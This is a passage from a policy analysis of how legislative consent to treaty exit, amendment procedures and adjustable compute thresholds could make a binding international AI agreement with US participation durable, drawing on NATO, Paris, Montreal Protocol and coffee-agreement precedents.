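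Part of her evidence comes from a survey of 4,000 Americans before the 2024 election. They read about a president's response to a foreign crisis. The president was Kamala Harris for half of them and Donald Trump for the other half. People tended to approve of a response from their own party's president and disapprove of the same response from the other party's. The survey did not cover leaving treaties, but a president whose supporters judge foreign policy this way has little reason to fear losing their support after an exit.

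The Iran nuclear deal fits Myrick's account. Many in the Obama White House initially expected moderate Republicans to support it, but Myrick thinks the approaching Republican primary gave members of Congress a reason to attack the negotiations. She asks whether a less polarized Congress could have supported some version of the deal, and whether that version would have lasted. Nobody can know, but a veto over exit would have depended on the same Republicans.

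A new foreign enemy might seem likely to bring the parties back together. Myrick's *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021) tested this in three ways:

- An analysis of congressional speeches found some evidence that crises once made talk about a foreign adversary less partisan. Many recent crises went with more partisan talk.
- In polls, the gap between the parties' approval of the president narrowed during security crises, but the effect faded quickly.
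- In an experiment, 2,500 Americans read intelligence reports about threats from China. Information from nonpartisan experts brought the parties' attitudes to China closer together, but the same information with a partisan message drove them further apart. Neither made supporters of the two parties dislike each other less.

Myrick finds American foreign policy less polarized than that of South Korea, Taiwan or Israel, and she lists some subjects on which the American parties still agree: sanctions on hostile governments, defence spending, human rights abroad and investment in technological competition. Most of these involve pressing a rival or outspending it, so they are weak evidence that the parties would agree to limit their own country's freedom in return for a rival's promise.

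Cross-party support for alliances is less certain. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* reports surveys of American voters in 2022 and 2023. Voters given a neutral description of South Korea supported defending it even at the risk of casualties, though Republicans were consistently less supportive than Democrats. Republicans in particular responded to messages from party leaders and to language like Trump's, while appeals to duty had little effect on anyone. If these findings hold, agreement on an alliance could disappear quickly once a party's leader turns against it.

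### NATO and the Paris Agreement

Until 2023, presidents had the same practical freedom to leave NATO and the Paris Agreement, but they used it very differently.

| Step in the Paris Agreement | President | Formal notice to the UN | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | Obama | 3 September 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
| Left | Trump | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Rejoined | Biden | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
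| Left again | Trump | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |

Every change of party in the White House since 2016 has reversed American policy on the Paris Agreement. Trump announced the first exit on 1 June 2017 but had to wait until November 2019 to give notice. He ordered the second exit on the first day of his second term.

No US president has given notice of leaving NATO. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 barred members from leaving during its first 20 years in force. From August 1969 to December 2023, ten presidents kept the United States in NATO although neither the treaty's waiting period nor an American statute prevented them from leaving.

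A difference in exit rules cannot explain these two records, so the comparison supports cross-party agreement over legal barriers as the explanation. It is not proof, because leaving NATO would also harm the United States more. For instance, American forces rely on European bases for operations in the Middle East.

Agreement on NATO weakened at the presidential level. Trump reportedly considered leaving during his first term, although most of Congress still supported the alliance. A partner that looked only at Congress would have missed the danger, because a party's nominee can oppose a treaty that most of the party's legislators support. A veto over exit is most useful when the president and legislators are split in this way.

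Congress created a legal barrier to leaving the North Atlantic Treaty in Section 1250A of the defence act for 2024. The Congressional Research Service believes this is the first statute to forbid a president to withdraw from a treaty unilaterally. The president needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress to suspend or leave the treaty. The section also requires the president to notify Congress at least 180 days before an exit and bans spending on an unapproved one.

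Trump came close to testing the law in 2026. In April, angry that allies would not join his war with Iran, he told Reuters he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO, according to The New Republic's *Trump Threatens to Leave NATO*. He did not announce an exit in his televised speech that night, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026) noted. By July, PISM's *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law* (2026) saw little short-term risk of exit, citing that month's NATO summit in Ankara, the long withdrawal procedure and the unresolved constitutional dispute. The law may therefore have discouraged an exit even though no court has upheld it.

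### Staying in without cooperating

A bar on exit keeps a state in a treaty, but its partners usually want the troops, money or restraint that the treaty was supposed to bring. In June 2017, Trump said that the United States would stop implementing its emissions target under the Paris Agreement and stop paying into the Green Climate Fund, yet the country remained a party for more than three years afterward. It was outside the agreement for only 107 days between November 2016 and January 2026, so its membership record makes its performance look far better than it was.

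NATO membership requires even less. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026) summarises a July meeting of congressional staff, scholars and lawyers. Some participants pointed out that the treaty obliges the United States to do very little, so a president could obey a court order to stay and still severely weaken the alliance. One participant had recently found European governments less worried about formal exit than about the United States leaving key posts empty, blocking exercises and decisions, or preventing Europeans from responding to a Russian attack. The ban on suspending the treaty might cover the most extreme of these actions, but it would be hard to apply to an empty post.

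Congress can also try to legislate for performance. Under the defence act for 2026, American forces in Europe cannot stay below 76,000 for more than 45 days unless the Pentagon assesses the effects, consults allies and then waits 60 days, according to El Cronista's *US troops are leaving Germany as Donald Trump meets Vladimir Putin*. This law is weaker than the bar on exit because the president needs an assessment rather than consent. Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) adds that the floor applied only to money for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

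By November, allies expected a cut of about 5,000 troops from roughly 80,000, which would still breach the floor. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) attributes the smaller figure to higher European defence spending and the Pentagon's need for European bases in the Iran war. The administration could also argue that its review had already met the law's conditions. Troops may therefore stay mainly because the government finds them useful.

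Cross-party agreement can protect the performance of a commitment more directly than legal barriers to exit can. In the late 1970s, President Carter announced that he would withdraw American troops from South Korea. The armed forces and leaders of both parties in Congress objected, and Carter curtailed the withdrawal.

To include this difference in the three-term example, suppose that a president who wants to leave but cannot delivers only half of the promised cooperation. If the legislature blocks half of exits, the partner's expected gain falls from 2.19 to about 1.99, just below the 2 it needs to sign, so it refuses. If blocked presidents deliver nothing, the gain is 1.80, which is still more than the 1.53 without a veto, because a later president who supports the treaty finds it in force. Much less cooperation is lost if few presidents want to leave.

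### Whether a court would enforce the bar

A president has already ignored a statute milder than a ban on withdrawal. In 2019 Congress required the administration to give it 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. In 2020 the administration told the other parties that it was leaving, but it did not give Congress that notice, and the Justice Department declared the requirement unconstitutional. Some members protested, but Congress took no action as a body.

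The NATO law would give judges more reason to hear a challenge to a withdrawal. When the Supreme Court dismissed the challenge to Carter's exit from the Taiwan treaty in 1979, four justices thought politicians should settle the dispute. Lewis Powell voted to dismiss because Congress had not formally opposed the exit, but wrote that the court would have had a duty to rule if Congress had done so. In 2012 the court ruled that judges could decide whether a foreign policy statute interfered with the president's powers. The Congressional Research Service thinks that ruling makes the court less likely to dismiss another case for the reason the four justices gave.

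Finding someone with the right to sue may be harder. American courts require a plaintiff to show a personal injury, and they rarely accept a lost vote in Congress as one. An early version of the NATO law would have set up a process for authorising the House or Senate to sue. According to Brookings, negotiators dropped it to save the rest of the provision. Participants in the July meeting suggested other plaintiffs, including Americans who work directly for NATO and defence contractors. There are perhaps fewer than 100 such employees, and the contractors would have a clear injury but little wish to sue the administration.

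Timing is also a problem. A suit filed before the president gives notice may be too early, and one decided after the treaty's one-year notice period may be too late.

Participants also worried that asking for an order against the president would turn the case into a fight over whether courts can issue one. Largely for that reason, they preferred to ask for a declaration that the United States had not validly left. Allies could cite the declaration in treating the United States as a member, but international law would not clearly support them, since a notice signed by the president is normally enough to withdraw.

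### Whether law can replace agreement

Congress is unlikely to pass a legal barrier to leaving a treaty that divides the parties, though that is where a barrier would be most useful if it could replace agreement between them. In January 2019 the House of Representatives voted 357 to 22 to ban spending on withdrawing from NATO. That May, it voted 231 to 190 to ban spending on withdrawing from the Paris Agreement, with only three Republicans in favour. The Republican Senate took up neither bill.

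Four years later, the Senate added the NATO bar to the annual defence bill by 65 votes to 28, and at least 14 Republicans must have voted for it. A president who supported NATO then signed the bill into law. A president who wanted to keep the option of leaving could have vetoed it, and Congress would have needed two thirds of both houses to override the veto. Congress therefore has its best chance to bar exit before a president hostile to the treaty takes office, when the bar may seem unnecessary.

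The law can outlast the support behind it. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, was one of its two lead sponsors. In 2026, as Trump's secretary of state, he said Washington would have to re-examine its relations with NATO after the Iran war, Arab News reported. His change of tone did not alter the statute, which only a new act of Congress could repeal.

Some cross-party support remains. In September 2026 a Democrat and a Republican introduced the NATO Shield Act (Raufoglu 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*). It would require the president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering an exit, and would end any action to withdraw after 30 days unless Congress approved it.

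A legal bar on exit is therefore most valuable as protection against a later loss of cross-party agreement. Suppose the chance that the president wants to leave the treaty is 0.1 in the first term, 0.3 in the second and 0.5 in the third.

| Who decides on exit | Chance of surviving one term | Two terms | Three terms | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President alone | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 1.85 |
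| Legislature refuses half of exits throughout | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 2.36 |
| Legislature refuses 50%, then 30%, then 10% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 2.11 |

The last row is the most realistic, because legislators are likely to turn against a treaty along with their party's leaders. The partner still gains enough to sign, but if blocked presidents deliver only half of what the treaty requires, its gain falls to about 2.03, which leaves almost no margin. The law adds much less if cross-party agreement lasts. If the chance of a president who wants to leave stays at 0.1, a legislature that refuses half of exits raises the gain only from 2.44 to 2.71, and the partner would have signed without the law.

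## Keeping an entrenched AI agreement adjustable

Making a treaty hard to leave can also make it hard to change. Amendments often need the same domestic approval as the original treaty, so a legislature that can block exit can usually block an update. This matters little for a treaty on a stable subject, such as a border, but an AI agreement would regulate a technology that changes within months, so members that could neither leave nor update it might soon be enforcing outdated limits.

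In the three-term example, a legislature that blocks half of exits raises the partner's expected gain to 2.19. But suppose nobody can update the treaty, and its value to the partner falls from 1 in the first term to 0.5 in the second and 0.25 in the third. The expected gain is then about 1.37, less than the 1.53 from a treaty that a president can revoke alone but the parties keep up to date.

### Why flexibility can make a promise last

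Trade negotiators have long dealt with a version of this problem by using escape clauses, which let a government suspend a promise for a time without breaking or leaving the agreement. Almost all trade agreements contain one. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled two governments that first bargain over the penalty for using such a clause and then trade repeatedly. In each period, an unexpected shock may increase domestic pressure for protection. Each government knows the pressure it faces now, but neither knows what it or the other will face later.

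Whether the clause helps depends on the size of the penalty for using it. In an invented example, a government values future cooperation at 5, and a shock lets it gain some amount by suspending its promise for a year. With no penalty, it suspends whenever the gain is above zero, so the agreement doesn't restrain it. With a penalty of 2, it suspends only for gains above 2 and then returns. With a penalty of 6, it would lose less by quitting than by using the clause, so it quits for good whenever the gain is above 5. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that agreements with an escape clause that carries a moderate penalty last longer than agreements without one.

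An entrenched agreement should also be easier to reach if its terms can be adjusted. James Fearon pointed out that governments bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for a long time. A veto over exit lengthens that time, so it may delay the deal it is supposed to protect. If governments can revise the terms later, they have less at stake in the first negotiation.

Escape clauses suit trade better than AI. A government that raises a tariff for a year can lower it again, but a company that trains a prohibited model during a suspension still has the model when the suspension ends. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements on nuclear weapons had no escape clause. An AI agreement would probably need ways to change its rules for everyone rather than ways for one member to suspend them.

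Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, describes the right to leave as insurance against an agreement that turns out badly. It leads more states to join and may lead them to accept deeper obligations, but it also gives each state less reason to invest in a treaty that its partners could soon leave. Treaties without an exit clause can still lose members. The Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization, which had no such clause, and rejoined within a few years.

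States may also violate obligations that they can neither adjust nor escape. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* lists other forms of insurance, including amendment procedures and expiry dates, and cites the lawyer Richard Bilder's observation that a treaty with easy withdrawal needs them less. A treaty with a veto over exit therefore needs them more.

Planned expiry suits agreements whose effects are hard to predict. In the formal model in Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, governments do not know at first how an agreement will divide the gains, but they learn from experience. The more uncertain they are, the more they want a limited term followed by renegotiation. Noise, or variation in results that the agreement did not cause, weakens the case for renegotiating because it makes experience less informative. An AI agreement would be noisy, since a year without accidents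 could mean that the limits worked or that the danger was smaller than people feared. Haftel and Thompson (2018) likewise argue in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* that governments reopen investment treaties after learning about their consequences.

Koremenos's best-known example is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which gave each exporting country a quota that importing countries helped to enforce. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African countries were producing more each year and wanted room to grow. Quotas also determined voting weights, so Koremenos thinks a permanent division would have made the dispute intractable. The agreement's fixed term made the division tolerable. The members changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's fell from 39.2 percent of the total in the first agreement to 30.8 percent in the last.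 In *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (2002), she presents fixed terms as a way to cope with unpredictable shifts in power, which AI could cause.

Igami (2015), in *Market Power in International Commodity Trade*, estimates that the coffee agreements raised prices 75 percent above what competing exporters would have charged. This transferred about $12 billion a year from consumers to exporting countries. When the quota system lapsed in 1989, prices fell, and Igami attributes four fifths of the fall to the lapse. Koremenos regards the ending as a success because the agreements had served their Cold War purpose. But it left coffee growers facing lower prices, and a state that had given up computing capacity in reliance on an AI agreement could also be left worse off when the term ran out.

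### A threshold that loses its meaning

AI rules often use the amount of computing used to train a model as a rough measure of its capability. Suppose a treaty applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models. As researchers improve their methods, they need less computing to reach the same capability. If the amount falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the same capability takes about 2.8 × 10²⁴. A company could then stay below the threshold and lawfully train the kind of model the treaty was meant to cover.

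The lower rate is close to the main estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly factors between 1.8 and 5.3, so a factor of 6 is slightly above that range. A factor of 6 is still worth considering because some of the same researchers found higher rates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Neither rate is a forecast for dangerous capabilities. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text. Models can also become more capable by using more computing after training, which a training threshold does not count.

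Treaty amendments move slowly by comparison. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer have amended it five times, and the United States ratified each amendment between 15 months and six years after adoption, with a median of just under four years. Not all of the delay was due to the Senate, which received the 2016 amendment only in November 2021 and approved it ten months later. The Senate has been quicker with some arms treaties, approving the INF Treaty within six months of signature and New START within nine.

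| Time since the parties set the threshold | Computing needed if it falls by a factor of 3 a year | By a factor of 6 a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 8 months | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years and 10 months (median for the ozone amendments) | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ |

### Who can change a number, and how fast

Negotiators have found several ways to update a treaty without ratifying it again. The times in this table start at the decision and exclude the months of preparation before it.

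| Device | Who decides | Time to take effect | Can one state refuse the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | The parties, by consensus or a special two-thirds majority | 8 to 10 months | No |
| Technical annex with tacit acceptance (ship safety) | Two thirds of the parties, unless enough states object | At least 18 months | Yes, by objecting in time |
| Chemical weapons schedules | The executive council, or all the parties if one objects | About 9 months without an objection | No |
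| Delegated threshold (EU AI Act) | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 3 to 6 months | No |
| Sunset with renewal | The parties | On a date set in advance | Depends on the treaty |
| Fixed-date vote | A national legislature | On a date set in advance | Yes |

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out the adjustment procedure. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting, and the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt it, as long as that group includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds even the parties that voted against it.

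In London on 29 June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took effect in August 1992. Adjustments adopted in 1992 took effect after ten months, and those adopted in 1995 after eight, as the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* and its notice *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) show. Adjustments can change limits only on substances the treaty already covers. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which is why HFCs needed the Kigali Amendment.

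The parties also changed who could block an adjustment. Until the 1990 amendment (text published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency), the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled substances. An AI treaty that similarly weighted votes by computing power might let the United States block any change on its own. If every state had one vote, the leading AI states could be outvoted and might refuse to join.

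Under tacit acceptance, a state's silence on an amendment counts as consent, not as refusal, which is the usual rule. The 1960 convention on safety at sea required two thirds of its parties to accept each amendment, and none of the amendments adopted under it took effect. Under the 1974 convention, an amendment to the technical rules takes effect unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. A state that objects is not bound by the amendment. This exemption would weaken an AI treaty, because the state that most wants to train larger models could object to a lower threshold and keep the old one.

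The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in schedules that determine what companies must declare and what inspectors may check. A proposed change goes to the executive council, whose recommendation stands if no party objects within 90 days. In October 2018, after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents. A party objected, so the proposal went to the full conference, which approved it in November 2019. The change took effect in June 2020, 20 months after it was proposed, even though few governments wanted to defend the chemicals.

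A threshold can change faster when the power to adjust it is delegated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can change that figure, and the act mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, has three months to object and can ask for three more. But the parties to a global AI treaty would not have the EU's shared courts and executive.

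A sunset clause ends an agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, after which a majority of the parties could extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent without asking national legislatures to ratify it again. New START allowed a single extension of up to five years, which Presidents Biden and Putin agreed to in 2021. But if renewal needs the president's agreement, a hostile president can get around a veto over exit by waiting for the treaty to end. Negotiators could avoid this by making renewal automatic unless the legislature votes against it.

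A 1994 law lets members of Congress force a vote every five years on withdrawing approval of American membership in the World Trade Organization. The House rejected withdrawal by 363 votes to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005. Such a vote gives opponents a lawful way to seek withdrawal and lets partners see how much support remains, but five years is far too long to wait before updating a computing threshold.

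### When treaty partners decide and American courts do not follow

A change that binds the United States internationally may still have no effect on American companies. The main ruling on this is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (*NRDC v. EPA*, 2006), from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A 1997 adjustment required developed countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical.

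In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses, of which 7,659 could be new production. The rest had to come from stocks, and each government was supposed to take its available stocks into account. The EPA authorised the maximum new production without subtracting the stocks American companies already held, which may have been as large as the whole year's allowance. The NRDC, an environmental group, sued the EPA.

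The court ruled for the EPA, holding that the parties' later decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act, so federal courts could not enforce them. If they were, the judges reasoned, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or let that body amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. They added that if the members of a treaty on saving fuel later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think that American law had changed.

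The judges treated the decisions as political commitments for governments to enforce by negotiation. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a commentary on an international law blog, questioned that reading. The ruling concerned only decisions that supplied details the treaty lacked, which both the majority and Judge Harry Edwards, who wrote separately, distinguished from interpreting an ambiguous term. A decision on how to count training operations might therefore carry more weight in court if the treaty already used that term without defining it.

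Adjustments have a firmer basis because Congress provided for them in 1990, when it wrote the Montreal Protocol into the Clean Air Act and defined the treaty to include adjustments that the parties adopt. Both sides in the case agreed that the 2004 decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not decide whether Congress may accept future changes automatically. Congress later became more cautious. It told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide on a schedule no stricter than the treaty's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998", so any later tightening would require a new statute.

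Congress could reduce the legal risk for an AI treaty by authorising an American agency to set the threshold by regulation after the parties agree on a number. The rule's legal force would then come from Congress rather than from foreign votes. But the regulation could take a year, during which the computing needed for a given capability would fall by another factor of 3 to 6, and an agency under a hostile president might never issue it. A deadline that citizens or companies could enforce in court would help with both problems.

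### What to entrench and what to delegate

These devices suggest dividing an AI agreement into two parts. The first would cover membership, the right to inspect and the notice period. It would be hard to change, and requiring the legislature's consent to exit would protect it. The second would contain numbers and definitions, which the parties or an expert body could revise within months.

Investment treaties show that negotiators can set how easily a state can leave separately from how flexible the other terms are. In *Never Let Me Go*, Huikuri and Shim (2024) coded the exit clauses of 2,536 such treaties. Some allow exit at any time, and others only after periods ranging from five years to several decades. Democracies whose companies invest abroad tended to have longer commitment periods with less democratic partners, even after Huikuri and Shim accounted for the flexibility of the treaties'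 other terms. They also argue that a state that likes today's terms will still want an easy exit if it is unsure what it will want later. Adjustable numbers in an AI agreement may therefore reduce the demand for an exit without removing it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention supports most of the proposed split, with one important correction. Its schedules are adjustable, but an amendment to its definition of a chemical weapon would fail if a single party voted against it. That definition covers any toxic chemical held for a forbidden purpose, whether or not it is on a schedule, so Novichok agents were illegal weapons even before they were added to the schedules in 2020. An AI treaty could similarly entrench a description of the dangerous capabilities it forbids and delegate only the technical definitions, such as how to count operations when a company trains one model on another's output.

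The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also shows why core definitions should be hard to change. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that allowed tests of space-based defences, which most people had thought it banned. Under that reading, the United States would have remained a party but with a much weaker obligation. Congress responded by restricting money for such tests, which was easier because the Senate had approved the treaty on the older reading.

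The right to enter a data centre belongs in the entrenched part of the agreement, but inspectors' methods belong in the adjustable part because they have to change with the technology. A procedure designed for one huge cluster of chips could miss training that a company spreads over several smaller ones.

The coffee agreement suggests a limit on what states will delegate. Its members bargained mainly over quotas, since one country's gain was another's loss, and they renegotiated the quotas at the end of each term instead of letting an expert body change them. A single threshold for every developer is easier to delegate. National caps on AI chips would be more like coffee quotas, and states would probably insist on negotiating those themselves.

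The United States has not yet tested a treaty that combines adjustable numerical commitments with a legal bar on unilateral withdrawal by the president. The Montreal Protocol's numerical commitments can be adjusted, but Congress has never barred presidents from leaving it. Congress has barred presidents from unilaterally leaving NATO, whose founding treaty contains no numerical commitments to adjust.

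### Whether adjustable numbers could empty the treaty

If the parties can change the treaty's numbers, they can also make it meaningless. If they raised the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, the United States would still be a member and inspectors would still have a right of entry, but companies would have nothing to declare. A president who could not win the legislature's consent to leave might seek such a change instead, because the president's officials represent the country at meetings of the parties. The methyl bromide exemptions are a mild example of parties weakening a treaty from within. In the first year of the supposedly complete phase-out, the United States had permission to use about 35 percent as much as in 1991.

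A government may be able to weaken an AI agreement without winning a vote. If it can prevent the parties from lowering the threshold, the rule will weaken as algorithms improve.

A treaty could counter this by lowering the threshold automatically, say by a factor of 3 each year, unless the parties vote to stop. If the computing needed actually fell by a factor of 6 a year, the threshold would be 4 times too high after two years, compared with 36 times if nobody had changed it. The danger is that the rule would keep extending to smaller companies and eventually universities even if progress slowed or society learned to cope with a capability.

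Another safeguard is to make the rules harder to loosen than to tighten, as the American HFC law does. An AI treaty might let two thirds of the parties lower the threshold but require American officials to get Congress's consent before voting to raise it. Rosendorff and Milner's argument applies here too, because a government under pressure has more reason to leave or cheat if relief is too hard to obtain. As a compromise, the treaty could let the parties raise the threshold by a limited amount, perhaps doubling it once a year, without going back to their legislatures.

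The Montreal Protocol's record is encouraging, since its parties mostly used their power to tighten the limits. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and two rounds of adjustments lowered the limit to zero, effective in 1996. American exemptions for methyl bromide also shrank, and ended after 2016. But chemical companies could profit from selling substitutes for the banned substances. An AI developer has no comparable substitute to sell when a treaty stops it from training a larger model, so the parties would more often face pressure to loosen the limits.

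## What form of US participation an AI agreement would need

At the end of 2026 the United States had not joined any binding agreement that limits AI development. Its main international promises about AI were political commitments, which President Trump or a successor could drop without notice.

### American commitments in December 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and accept an outside auditor and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and no foreign government signed it. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report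 on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington that September and agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Reuters, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). He did not say whether the channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

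The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. China's state news agency quoted Xi speaking more generally about keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included the agreement on military decisions. Neither government therefore has a text to hold the other to.

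In September 2024, the United States signed its only binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. President Biden left office without ratifying it, and a signature alone does not make a country a party. The convention does not limit how capable a model may be, and parties can leave on about three months' notice. President Trump is unlikely to ratify it, since he has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

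Congress may be more willing to act. Democrats won back the House in November and will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44 from January 2027, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). Divided government would make a veto over exit unusually strong, but Congress would have to create that veto by statute, and Trump could refuse to sign. "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," he said after the election (Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026)).

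### How the proposals handle exit

The most detailed proposal for an AI treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility.

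The MIRI draft has no end date. A party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the usual wording in arms control treaties, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, under the coalition's supervision. If it later works towards superintelligence, the draft authorises other states to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber sabotage or military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a withdrawing party's duties go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties.

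*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends much easier terms. The agreement would last five years and cap the computing power used for training. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state facing extraordinary events could leave on four months' notice.

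| | MIRI draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months |
| What the leaving state must do | Give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Cite extraordinary events |
| Who within the state decides to leave | Not addressed | Not addressed |

In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that would let companies keep developing large models as long as they passed audits. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks became unacceptable. This treaty might be easier to join because it would impose little burden at first. But a president would be most tempted to leave just after the institutes had ordered a pause, when partners most needed the United States to stay.

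In American practice, the president would decide whether to leave an AI agreement. Neither the MIRI draft's withdrawal article nor Finke's recommendation addresses who within a country has the authority to make that decision. The draft leaves it to "each Party", and Finke suggests modelling the most important nations as rational actors, as if each country had one lasting set of preferences.

The MIRI draft also lets the main members change the treaty without their legislatures' approval. Amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees, and its initial members are the United States and China. Even if Congress had barred exit, an American president could agree with China to shorten the notice period or remove the duty to disable chips. A law against unilateral exit would therefore have to cover American votes on such amendments, while leaving technical thresholds adjustable.

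### Five ways for the United States to join

The table assumes the president wants the agreement, because every form of US agreement requires a president willing to make it.

| Form | Time to take effect | Approval needed | Who can end it | What survives exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | Immediate | President | President, at any time | Nothing binding |
| Sole executive agreement | Days or weeks | President | President, after any notice period | Nothing binding |
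| Congressional-executive agreement with a bar on unilateral exit | Months | Both houses and the president; in practice usually 60 senators | President with Congress's consent, if courts uphold the bar | Whatever domestic rules the statute contains, unless they lapse with the agreement |
| Article II treaty with the same bar as a condition | Months to years | 67 senators if all vote, then the president | President with the consent the condition requires, if courts uphold it | Nothing, unless Congress also passes a law |
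| Any of these with an implementing statute | Usually months more | Both houses and the president | As above; ending the statute takes another act | Limits on American companies, but not partners' inspection rights |

A sole executive agreement is quick, but it might not be able to limit AI development. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 forbids obliging the United States to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or further legislation from Congress. Nobody knows whether a court would treat computing power as an armament, but a limit on military AI would be close to a limit on armaments.

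The president cannot create new duties for American companies by signing an agreement with China. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not turn a treaty obligation into domestic law without Congress. A president could use powers Congress has already granted, as Biden did in a 2023 executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. An AI agreement that relied on similar orders would be just as easy to undo.

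Congress has some leverage despite the president's veto, because a president who wants a working limit on American companies needs legislation, and Congress can insist that the same bill bar exit from the agreement. Trump might refuse, but he would then have an agreement he could not fully carry out.

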